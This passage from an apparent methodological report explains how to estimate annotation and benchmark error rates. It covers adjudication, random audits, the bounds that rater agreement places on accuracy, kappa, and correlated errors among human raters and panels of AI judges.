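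The annotators' true miss rate could be lower than the roughly 80% these figures imply, because the adjudicators sometimes counted false citations and missing information as errors, which the annotators' instructions had left out. It could also be higher, because about half of the sections never reached an adjudicator, and any error in them that both the annotators and GPT-5 overlooked still counts as correct text. Adjudicating a random sample of those sections would have shown how many such errors there are.

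### One experiment scored against two expert standards

Different experts can also produce different references for the same items. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI classifier, at least four weeks apart.

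The knee X-rays came from a public repository, which labelled half of them healthy and half diseased. Baltay and colleagues had a radiologist and two radiologists in training grade the images separately, without seeing those labels, then meet to settle their differences. This panel gave 23 of the 50 images a grade too uncertain to count as either healthy or diseased. It judged five of the 25 "healthy" knees to be diseased and none of the "diseased" knees to be healthy.

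| Reference | Images | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel, without uncertain images | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The AI's help made a statistically significant difference with the repository's labels, but the main analysis found no significant benefit with the panel's. That held whether the analysis left out the uncertain images, counted them all as healthy or counted them all as diseased. Two other tests on the 27 clear images found a small but significant gain, so the AI may have helped a little.

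Leaving out the uncertain images reduced the measured benefit more than relabelling did. On the 27 clear images, the main analysis showed no significant benefit even when answers were scored against the repository's labels. The students had gained most on the 23 uncertain images, where the classifier steered them towards the repository's answers. The classifier was trained on labels from the same repository, so a higher score on those images may mean only that the students agreed with the repository more often.

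The panel's labels aren't necessarily better than the repository's. Before the meeting, agreement among its members on the five-grade scale was low, with a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the meeting, they sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets of individual grades. They also graded more severely on average than the repository, which could explain the five reversals without any mistake in the original labels. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude that the result depends on the reference, without claiming that theirs is correct.

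### Suspicious items and random samples

Experts' time is expensive, so auditors often give experts the items most likely to be wrong. This finds errors efficiently, but the share of errors among these items is usually far higher than in the whole dataset.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten AI models on 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged a question when at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same answer and the benchmark marked it wrong. An AI verifier checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions against authoritative sources and found that the benchmark was wrong and the models were right in 238, or 23.8%. Berriche and colleagues stress that 23.8% is the share of flags that were right. The 238 questions are 0.5% of the total, but the real error rate could be well above that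 because nobody checked the unflagged questions.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited a benchmark in which models calculate medical scores from patients' notes. AI agents recalculated the answers, and doctors then worked out the answers to 50 of the cases where the agents and the benchmark differed most. The benchmark was wrong in 80% of these 50 cases. For the whole test set, the agents' results suggest an error rate of at least 27%.

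An audit can combine targeted and random samples if it weights them correctly. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), Liu, Qiao and colleagues checked the reference queries in a text-to-SQL benchmark of 508 questions. An AI audit had flagged 73 queries as probably defective. Two database experts checked all 73, along with random samples of the queries the AI had examined but not flagged and of those it had never examined.

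| Group | Questions | Checked | Defective | Estimated defects in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 40 (54.8%) | 40 |
| Examined, not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 (20.0%) | 26 |
| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 3 (7.5%) | 23 |
| All | 508 | 153 | 51 | 89 |

The experts found defects in 51 of the 153 queries they checked, or 33%. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated 89 defects in 508 questions, or 17.5%, with an interval of 12% to 23%. Fewer than half of the estimated defects were among the flagged queries.

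This calculation requires a random sample. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 annotations in a benchmark of questions about long documents. The audit started from questions where one AI system's confident answer disagreed with the benchmark's. Zhang writes that the error rate of the whole benchmark remains unknown because estimating it would take a uniform random audit.

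Software that searches for label errors can't replace the random sample either. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. An automated method estimated the error rate at 2% to 6% and found at most 23% of the wrong labels. The method flags labels that are improbable according to a model trained on the same data. When a whole type of page consistently has the wrong label, the model learns to predict that label, so the method doesn't flag it.

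### Reading the items that nobody flagged

Checking a sample of unflagged items gives an upper bound on how many errors an audit missed. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from people's conversations with an AI companion and had an AI auditor check 1,530 of its entries. The auditor raised a serious question about 443. Human reviewers confirmed a defect in half to three-quarters of the flagged entries they read, depending on the type. They also read 119 unflagged entries and found no defects in the reference replies or the evidence cited for them. If those 119 are a fair sample, the rule of three implies that at most about 2.5% of the unflagged entries have such defects.

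Behnam and colleagues call the 2.5% figure the miss rate, but it is a share of unflagged entries, not of all defects. Of the 1,087 unflagged entries, 2.5% would be about 27 missed defects, compared with at least 220 defects among the flagged entries. The auditor could therefore have missed as many as 11% of the defects.

Ruling out smaller numbers of errors requires checking far more items. Suppose an auditor checks a random sample from 10,000 unflagged items and finds no errors. To be 95% confident that the 10,000 contained fewer than 100 errors, she has to check about 300 items. She has to check about 2,600 to be equally confident that there were fewer than 10, and 9,500 to be equally confident that there were none. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that no other way of choosing the items, even one that adapts to what the auditor finds, can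 give such a guarantee with substantially fewer checks.

An auditor can estimate an error rate by checking a small share of the labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested audit methods on 30,908 ImageNet photographs, of which 8.09% had wrong labels. One method typically needed 1,394 checks to estimate this rate to within two percentage points. A simple random sample of about 700 would be enough, but the auditor would have to fix its size in advance. With the paper's method, she can watch the results and stop once the interval around her estimate is narrow enough.

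### When the adjudicator is wrong

Adjudicators' own mistakes distort the results most where real errors are rare. Suppose 1% of the agreed items are wrong, and an expert misjudges 3% of the right items and 3% of the wrong ones. The flag-rate equation implies that she will mark 3.9% of the agreed items as wrong, nearly four times the true share. In the example with two raters, where 9.3% of the agreed items were wrong, she would report 11.7%, which raises the estimated error rate from 15% to 17%.

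Experts can remove many of these false alarms by taking a second look before they overturn a label the raters agreed on. Ding and Wu's reviewers did this, and ran the software where necessary. But this second look doesn't catch wrong labels that the expert accepted.

An organisation can measure how consistent its adjudicators are by having a second one judge some of the same items without seeing the first one's verdicts. Whenever the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. In Cecil and Freedman's study, this lower bound is 9.5% for the medical experts and 16.5% for the fact-checkers, assuming that each section has one right answer. Both groups judged disputed sections, so they may do better on ordinary ones. Ye and colleagues had only one doctor judge each case, so their data can't provide such a figure.

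Repeating an audit with the same auditor also measures consistency, if nothing else changes. Behnam and colleagues ran their audit twice, and for 1,434 of 1,530 entries (94%) the auditor made the same decision both times about whether to raise a serious question. But they had corrected faults in the auditor's instructions between the passes, so some of the 96 changes may be improvements.

When adjudicators disagree, researchers can calculate how much the result depends on who was right. The two experts in the text-to-SQL audit disagreed about whether 9 of the 153 queries were defective. The project's leader settled these after reading both experts' verdicts and reasons, so those decisions weren't independent. Liu and colleagues had decided in advance that the AI's flags would count as supported if defects were at least 25 percentage points more common among flagged queries than among those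 the AI had examined and passed. The difference was 34.8 points, but it could have been as low as 20.2 or as high as 38.7 if the leader had decided differently. Defects would still have been more common among flagged queries, but the difference wouldn't always have reached 25 points.

This range covers only the cases on which the experts disagreed. Both experts worked in the same laboratory as the researchers and had read examples of defects from the AI audit they were testing, so they could have made the same mistakes about queries on which they agreed.

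## What agreement between raters can and cannot prove about accuracy

An organisation that can't afford experts may have only its raters' answers. If two raters judged the same items, the organisation can count how often they agreed. Agreement doesn't prove that either rater is right, but disagreement limits how accurate the two can be.

### What disagreement proves

As the adjudication example showed, two raters' average error rate on yes-or-no items is half the share on which they disagree (D) plus the share that both get wrong (the joint error rate, J). Therefore

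average accuracy = 1 − D/2 − J

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) treats an equivalent equation as a postulate of evaluation because it follows from counting alone and holds for any two raters.

The organisation can observe D, but it can't observe J without another source of truth. If two raters agree on 80% of items, D is 20%.

| Both wrong (J) | Average accuracy |
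|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 1.3% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% |

The raters' answers fit every row equally well. Their disagreements prove that their average accuracy is at most 90%. They can't both be more than 90% accurate, but one could be perfect if the other were right 80% of the time. Their agreements prove nothing about accuracy, because even if the two had agreed on every item, their accuracy could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

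The upper limit of 1 − D/2 also holds when there are more than two possible answers, because at least one rater is wrong in every disagreement. But D is an estimate. If the raters agreed on 80 of 100 sampled items, the Wilson interval for their agreement runs from 71% to 87%, so the limit on their average accuracy could be as high as 93%.

### What independence would add

To get a single figure instead of a range, we have to assume something about J. The simplest assumption is that the raters are equally accurate and that their mistakes are unrelated. If each has accuracy a, they are both right on a² of the items and both wrong on (1 − a)², so

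agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

For 80% agreement, this equation gives two possible values for the raters' accuracy, 88.7% and 11.3%. Two raters who get most items wrong can agree just as often as two who get most items right, so ruling out the lower figure requires grounds other than their agreement.

Corrada-Emmanuel argues that earlier researchers were wrong to multiply overall error rates in this way whenever raters' errors are independent. The usual assumption, conditional independence, is that errors are unrelated among the faulty items and, separately, among the sound ones. The joint error rate is then

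J = prevalence × (product of miss rates) + (1 − prevalence) × (product of false-alarm rates)

If 20% of answers are faulty, and two raters each miss 40% of the faulty answers and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones, each rater is wrong 16% of the time. Multiplying 16% by 16% gives a 2.6% chance that both are wrong on the same answer. That is too low, because both raters do worse on the faulty answers. If their errors are independent within the faulty answers and within the sound ones, the correct figure is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 4%. The raters would then agree on 76% of answers. Solving a² + (1 − a)² = 0.76, which assumes fully independent errors, gives an accuracy (a) of 86.1% instead of the true 84%. Real raters may share far more mistakes than this, since some items are hard for everyone.

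### Raters who tend to be right together

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, make the weaker assumption that a rater is at least as likely to be right on items that another rater got right as on items in general. This is plausible because raters tend to find the same items easy.

The proof takes two steps. Two raters agree whenever both are right, so their agreement is at least the share of items on which both are right. By the assumption, that share is at least the product of their accuracies. Therefore

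first rater's accuracy × second rater's accuracy ≤ agreement

If the raters are equally accurate and agree on 80% of items, neither can be more than √0.8 = 89.4% accurate. The proof of this limit leaves out the items that both raters get wrong. On yes-or-no items those are agreements too, and the same assumption implies that they make up at least (1 − a)² of all items, where a is each rater's accuracy. Including them lowers the limit slightly, to 88.7%.

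Xu and colleagues tested the assumption on two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 images, each showing 20 to 40 objects, then the most common shape in another 100 images. On average, a worker correctly answered 83.6% of the colour images, and 85.0% of those that another given worker got right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. The assumption held in both tasks, though only narrowly for colours.

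The limit on accuracy can fail when one rater is strict and the other lenient. Suppose half of the items are faulty. The strict rater catches every faulty item but wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones, while the lenient rater passes every sound item but misses 20% of the faulty ones. Each is 90% accurate, which exceeds the limit of 89.4% (the square root of their 80% agreement rate). They agree on only 80% of items because they never make a mistake on the same item.

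Xu and colleagues also derive a limit on the average accuracy of K raters. The square of that average equals the average of the products for every possible pair, including each rater paired with herself. Replacing each product with the pair's agreement gives

average accuracy ≤ √(A + (1 − A)/K)

where A is the average agreement between different raters. For two raters who agree on 80% of items, this is √0.9, or 94.9%, which is worse than the 90% limit that needs no assumption. The formula is loose because a rater always agrees with herself, so each self-pairing counts as 100% even if she is often wrong. Self-pairings are half of all pairings with two raters but only a tenth with ten, so the limit falls as raters are added. At 80% agreement, it reaches 90.6% with ten raters and drops below 90% only with more than twenty.

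Xu and colleagues use an approximation that leaves out self-pairings and gives √A as the upper limit on the raters' average accuracy, where A is their average pairwise agreement. This is a reasonable estimate for a large panel, but with few raters, average accuracy can exceed it. If one of two raters is perfect and the other is 80% accurate, they agree on 80% of items, so √A is 89.4%, but their average accuracy is 90%.

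### Showing that a model beats the average annotator

Xu and colleagues wanted to find out whether an AI model could be more accurate than the annotators whose labels served as its answer key. This requires a lower limit on the model's accuracy and an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy.

Researchers usually score a model by its agreement with a combined human label, such as the majority vote. For yes-or-no items, the identity can be rearranged to show how far this score is from the model's true accuracy:

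model's accuracy − agreement = human label's error rate − 2J

Here J is the share of items on which the model and the human label are both wrong. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives the same equation for comparing a model with a group of other models. Agreement equals the model's accuracy if the model repeats exactly half of the human label's mistakes, understates it if the model repeats fewer, and overstates it if the model repeats more.

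Xu and colleagues assume that when the human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. On yes-or-no items, the model therefore repeats at most half of the wrong labels. Its agreement with the label is then a lower limit on its accuracy. If that lower limit is above the upper limit for the annotators, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

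They applied this test to published results on SNLI, where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and on SST, where annotators rate the sentiment of a text. The table also shows the limit of 1 − D/2, which requires no assumptions and is calculated from the paper's agreement figures.

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Xu and colleagues' limit for annotators | Limit from disagreement alone | Best model's agreement with human label |
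|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5 | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.9% |
| SST, two classes | 3 | 96.0% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| SST, five classes | 3 | 79.0% | 71.8% | 59.1% |

In all three cases, the limit from disagreement alone is lower than the limit from the theorem. SemBERT on SNLI and StructBERT on two-class SST therefore still pass the test without any assumption about how the annotators' errors are related. The five-class result is inconclusive because agreement with an unreliable label could be well below the model's true accuracy.

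Chance also affects the results. Xu and colleagues calculate a confidence of up to 99.99% for SemBERT but only 62% for StructBERT, whose test set was less than a fifth as large. These figures use the approximate limit, but the confidence for SemBERT stays above 99.9% with the limit derived from disagreement alone.

That confidence covers only sampling error and depends on the assumption about the model. In the colour and shape tests, the models were right more often than not when the majority vote was wrong, although the weaker one scored only 58% on shapes. But those models had trained on computer-generated images that the workers hadn't labelled. A model trained on human labels can learn the annotators' habitual mistakes, as happened with the mislabelled scanned documents in the last section.

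Suppose a human label is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items, and a model repeats 60% of those mistakes and is also wrong on another 5% of items. The model agrees with the label 91% of the time but is only 89% accurate. If the annotators' average accuracy were 90%, the test could declare the model better when it was worse. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels to check the assumptions, and warn that the assumptions may fail if annotators collude. Even a valid result shows only that the model is more accurate than an annotator picked at random, and the majority vote may be more accurate than either.

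### Ruling out impossible scorecards

An organisation may only need to know whether its raters could all meet some required standard. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, answers this without assuming anything about how errors are related. The method lists every scorecard the raters could have earned, given their answers, and raises an alarm if no scorecard has all of them meeting the standard.

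In one example, a rater labels 10 items, answering "a" to four and "b" to six. A scorecard has three numbers: how many items are truly "a", how many of those the rater got right, and how many of the true "b" items the rater got right. A 10-item test has 286 possible scorecards. The rater can't have more than four correct "a" answers or six correct "b" answers, which leaves 210.

The counts on a scorecard must also be consistent. A scorecard with seven true a items, three correct "a" answers and one correct "b" answer is impossible, because the other five "b" answers must have been given to a items, which makes eight a items. Only 35 scorecards pass this test, because the number of correct "a" answers can be anything from 0 to 4 and the number of correct "b" answers anything from 0 to 6, and 5 × 7 = 35. They still range from every answer wrong to every answer right, so one rater's totals can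 never set off the alarm.

The number of answers that two raters flag can show that they don't both meet an accuracy standard. Suppose one rater flags 10 of 100 answers and another flags 70, and the organisation requires each to judge correctly more than half of the faulty answers and more than half of the sound ones. The rater who flagged 10 can meet this standard only if fewer than 20 answers are faulty. The rater who flagged 70 passed the other 30, so she can meet it only if fewer than 60 are sound, and so more than 40 are faulty. The number of faulty answers can't be both below 20 and above 40, so at least one rater has fallen short.

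Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) describe this alarm for yes-or-no items in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. If a correct key exists, it never goes off without cause. They compare it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't identify the cause of a fire. The logical alarm doesn't show which rater is at fault, and it doesn't go off if all the raters fail in the same way.

Comparing only the raters' totals also misses some conflicts. If two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers but never the same one, their totals match, but they disagree on 20 answers, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives a similar example of two AI judges with identical totals who never agree, and explains that rules for pairs of raters would catch the conflict.

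Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrated the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders pick the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie. The graders were GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators, who voted as a panel.

| Grader | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Given these totals, the alarm is justified only if the required accuracy on each of the three verdicts is above two-thirds, although he reports that it goes off whenever the requirement is above 46%. If the correct verdicts were 6 for the first answer, 15 for the second and 4 ties, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of each kind. Even when the alarm is justified, it gives little idea of how badly a grader did. Judged by the majority verdict of other human experts, GPT-4 was right on only one of the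 seven ties.

The experts' verdict may also be wrong. MT-Bench contains about 5,000 human judgments, and Corrada-Emmanuel cites an agreement rate of about 80% between its human experts. If two experts agree on 80% of comparisons (D = 0.2), their average accuracy is at most 1 − D/2, or 90%. He argues that anyone who publishes an answer key from experts who disagree should state how accurate all of the experts could have been if a correct key exists. He also suggests treating a proposed answer key as one more rater. If the alarm goes off only when the key is included, the errors could be in either the key or the raters' judgments.

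### Cohen's kappa and rare faults

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of the plain agreement rate, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree on most items even if they answer at random. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of each answer but assigned the answers at random. A negative kappa means they agree less often than that.

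Suppose two raters check 100 answers. Both pass 90, and each flags 5 that the other passes, so they agree on 90% of the answers. Each passes 95% and flags 5%, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. If they had instead both passed the same 45 answers and both flagged another 45, with the other 10 split as before, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

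James calls the combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". In this example, the low kappa points to a real problem, since the raters never agreed that any answer was faulty. But it doesn't measure their accuracy. If the 10 disputed answers are faulty and the rest are sound, each rater catches half of the faulty ones and raises no false alarms, which makes each rater 95% accurate. If all 100 answers are sound, each rater raises five false alarms and is still 95% accurate.

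Kappa also changes with the share of faulty answers, even when the raters' error rates stay the same. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of faulty answers and pass 90% of sound ones, and their errors are independent given whether the answer is faulty.

| Share of answers that are faulty | Each rater's accuracy | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 0.39 |
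| 1% | 90% | 82% | 0.07 |

Many researchers describe kappas with fixed labels from "poor" to "almost perfect", though James notes that the thresholds are disputed. On any such scale, these raters would seem much worse on the last batch than on the first, although they are equally accurate on both. A high kappa doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two raters who make all the same mistakes have a kappa of 1. In Xu and colleagues' tests, average kappa and accuracy were both higher for colours (0.60 and 83.6%) than for shapes (0.24 and 54.2%), but nobody could have calculated the accuracies from the kappas.

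One alternative is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one answer is much more common than the others. For the raters who agree on 90 passes and no flags, AC1 is about 0.89, even though they never flagged the same answer. Publishing the four counts (90, 5, 5 and 0) would let readers see this and calculate whichever measure they prefer.

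## Why agreement overstates accuracy when errors are shared

Accuracy is simple to estimate from agreement if raters' mistakes are unrelated, but real raters tend to make mistakes on the same items. When two raters are both wrong on a yes-or-no item, they give the same answer, which counts as agreement. They can therefore agree far more often than their accuracy would suggest.

### How correlated errors raise agreement

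Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no items with the same error rate, e. The correlation between their errors, φ (phi), is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. It compares the joint error rate, J, with e², the rate at which both would be wrong if their mistakes were unrelated:

φ = (J − e²) / (e(1 − e))

Rearranging gives J = e² + φe(1 − e). As the last section showed, the average error rate is D/2 + J, where D is the share of items on which the raters disagree, so D = 2(e − J). Substituting for J gives

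D = 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ)

If e is 30% and φ is 0.5, J is 0.09 + 0.105 = 19.5% and D is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. On 1,000 items, the two evaluators would on average both be wrong on 195 and disagree on 210.

| | Second rater right | Second rater wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater right | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| First rater wrong | 105 | 195 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 79% of the items. A reader who assumes that their mistakes are unrelated would solve a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79, where a is each rater's accuracy, and conclude that each is 88% accurate. Their actual accuracy is 70%. Of the 790 answers on which they agree, 195 are wrong, or about one in four.

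The next table shows how the reader's estimate grows with φ for raters who are always 70% accurate.

| φ | Agreement | Accuracy if the reader assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 68.5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 89.5% | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The agreement rate alone isn't enough to calculate φ, because the formula has two unknowns. Raters who do no better than a coin flip would also agree on 79% of items if φ were 0.58. If φ is negative, as with the strict and lenient raters who never made the same mistake, the reader's estimate of accuracy is too low.

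### Where shared errors come from

Raters can share errors just because some items are harder than others. Suppose two raters each err on 5% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, and half of the items are hard. Even if they judge every item separately and have nothing else in common, both are wrong on about 15% of the items, compared with the 9% that their overall error rate of 30% would predict if errors were independent. The correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.30, and a reader who assumes independence would estimate their accuracy from their agreement as 82%, when it is actually 70%.

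A misleading cue can also lead judges to the same wrong answer. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a task in which people or AI models choose the better of two replies. If the worse reply is longer or comes first, many judges may prefer it for that reason. Agreement from more judges then adds little evidence that the choice is correct.

Suppose that 70 of 100 labels are right, 20 are wrong because of ordinary slips, and 10 are wrong because of a cue that misleads nearly everyone. Each reviewer passes 90% of the right labels, 10% of the slips and 90% of the cue-driven errors. A label that five reviewers have passed is almost certainly not a slip. But right labels and cue-driven errors pass equally often, so their ratio stays at 7 to 1 and the label has an 87.5% chance of being right. More passes can't raise that figure. A reader who knew only that reviewers pass 90% of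 right labels and about 37% of wrong ones, and who assumed independence, would calculate 99.5%. Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation can give a wrong label a probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

Raters who follow the same guideline will repeat its mistakes. If a guideline requires them to accept any answer that cites a source, they will all accept an answer whose source doesn't support it. Raters can also share gaps in knowledge. If none of them knows that a regulator has withdrawn a drug, they will all accept an answer that recommends it. James warns that a group of experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying a shared bias, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgments.

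Raters can also pick up mistakes from one another. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) asked people to review earlier annotators' error marks on machine translations, after adding false marks where no earlier annotator had marked an error. The researchers expected reviewers to keep almost none of the false marks, but they kept a median of 8.8% for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German. If two reviewers start from the same marks, each false mark that both keep counts as an agreement. To avoid this, the researchers measured agreement only between annotations from separate groups of people. Agreement still rose after the review, which suggests that seeing earlier work can also help reviewers find real errors.

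### Why kappa doesn't remove shared errors

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement on the same mistake.

Suppose half of the items are faulty and the two raters each misjudge 30% of the faulty items and 30% of the sound ones. Each then flags half of the items, so chance agreement is 50%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 58% of the items and kappa is (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.16. If the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.5, they agree on 79% and kappa is 0.58. Kappa more than triples, although each rater is still 70% accurate.

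### What shared errors do to a vote

Organisations often collect several judgments per item so that the raters' separate mistakes cancel out. Shared mistakes don't cancel. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

where n is the actual number of raters. This is the same correction as for several planted errors in one document. Five raters with a φ of 0.5 carry about as much information as 5/3, or 1.7, independent ones. Ten carry as much as 1.8, and no panel, however large, can reach 1/φ, which here is 2.

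The formula describes how precise an average is. It doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on how the raters come to share errors. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time. On half of the items they all follow the same cue and give the same answer, and on the other half they judge independently, which makes φ 0.5. The majority is right on 70% of the first half and 84% of the second, or 77% overall, compared with 84% if they had judged every item independently. Adding more raters could not raise the panel above 85%, because the first half would stay at 70%.

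Majority voting can increase the error rate. If each rater has a 60% chance of getting a particular kind of item wrong, the majority of five independent votes will be wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 will be wrong 85% of the time. The dataset then contains a wrong answer supported by a clear majority, and a team that rechecks only close votes may never review it.

### Panels of AI judges

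The most detailed measurements of shared errors come from studies of AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models from ten providers. Both used ChaosNLI, a collection of language tasks in which 100 people labelled each item, and counted a model as wrong when it differed from the most common human label. In the MNLI and SNLI tasks, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each study used 1,000 items per task.

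| Task | Effective votes, 9 models | Majority vote | Best single model | Effective votes, 32 models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.0 | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.2 | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.0 | 93.0% | 93.5% |

The larger panel had no more effective votes than the smaller one. In four of the six cases, one good model did better than the whole panel, but an organisation can't always tell in advance which model that will be. Grok 4.6, for example, agreed with people the least often of any model on MNLI and the most often on AlphaNLI.

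On MNLI, the nine model judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns, including more errors on harder items, but voted independently. Its majority vote was right about 94% of the time, 22 points more than the real panel's. Giving accurate judges more weight, or fitting a statistical model of their error rates, narrowed such gaps by at most 11%. Even on the 319 items where all nine judges gave the same answer, that answer matched the human majority only 91% of the time.

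All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas the simulation of independent voting predicted fewer than one. Just over half of the wrong answers on those 51 items were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. This suggests that the judges share a tendency to choose "contradiction" wrongly, as well as finding the same items difficult.

Li and colleagues tested 32 models as judges and found that all of them disagreed with the human label on 38 MNLI items, 8 SNLI items and 4 AlphaNLI items. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item per task. As Li and colleagues point out, errors can also cluster because some items are harder than others, so these counts don't identify the cause. But random guessing on hard items can't explain them. If 32 models guessed independently among three labels, all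 of them would miss the human label on about two items in a million, so something must have drawn them away from it.

On some of these items, the human label may be wrong. Both studies deliberately took about a third of their items from those on which people disagreed most, where the most common label may have won by only a few votes. On those items, the models may share a defensible reading that most people didn't choose. People share errors too, though apparently fewer than models do. Kohli reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the three tasks.

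### Errors that disagreement doesn't reveal

Many organisations call in a person only when two judges disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines what this rule misses when a system sorts network traffic into four levels of severity. The two judges were a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour method, which uses the labels of the most similar past cases.

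On 82,332 records with known labels, the two classifiers were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%, 3.5 times as many. The correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.61. They agreed on 86% of the records. A reader who assumed independent errors would estimate from this agreement that each classifier was about 93% accurate, when the true figure was about 80%.

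The full system, which combined the two classifiers' answers, made 17,000 errors, and 57% of them were on records where the classifiers agreed. A person who checked only the disagreements would have missed these. The most dangerous errors were underestimates of a threat's severity, and 91% of them were on records where the classifiers agreed. That figure is so high partly because the system chose the more severe rating whenever the classifiers disagreed, which removed most of the underestimates from the disagreements.

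The two classifiers worked in very different ways, but they had learned from the same records and used the same 30 features. McDonnell and colleagues also argue that better raters share more of their errors. When they enlarged the random forest, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point, φ rose from 0.58 to 0.61, and the share of errors that occurred when the classifiers agreed rose from 55% to 57%. These changes are small, and they had also reduced the number of features, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. How much raters share errors also depends on the task. In a second test, on hospital readmissions, φ was only 0.28 and 39% of the errors occurred when the classifiers agreed.

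### Human raters with and without an answer key

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) compared human raters' agreement with labels known by construction. Three legal analysts judged whether citations in court opinions and legal briefs supported the claims they were attached to. Original citations were labeled as supporting the claim, and those in which Verma had changed the cited case or page were labeled as not supporting it. Each analyst judged about 23 citations from each source, and all three judged the same 10.

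| | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| All three analysts agreed | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy implied by independence | 97% | 93% |
| Average match with the constructed labels | 88% | 84% |
| Lowest analyst's match | 77% | 70% |

The second row is based on agreement between pairs of analysts. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so average pairwise agreement was 93% for the opinions and 87% for the briefs. In both cases, this implies an accuracy more than eight points higher than the analysts' average match with the constructed labels. Kappa was no better a guide to accuracy, since it was 0.86 for the opinions and −0.07 for the briefs, although the average match differed by only four points between the two sets.

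Shared errors would produce a gap in this direction, but the study is too small to prove that they caused it. With 10 shared citations, one more disagreement would have lowered three-way agreement by 10 points. The constructed labels can also be wrong, because a citation may still support its claim after its page is changed, and a few of the original citations may never have supported their claims.

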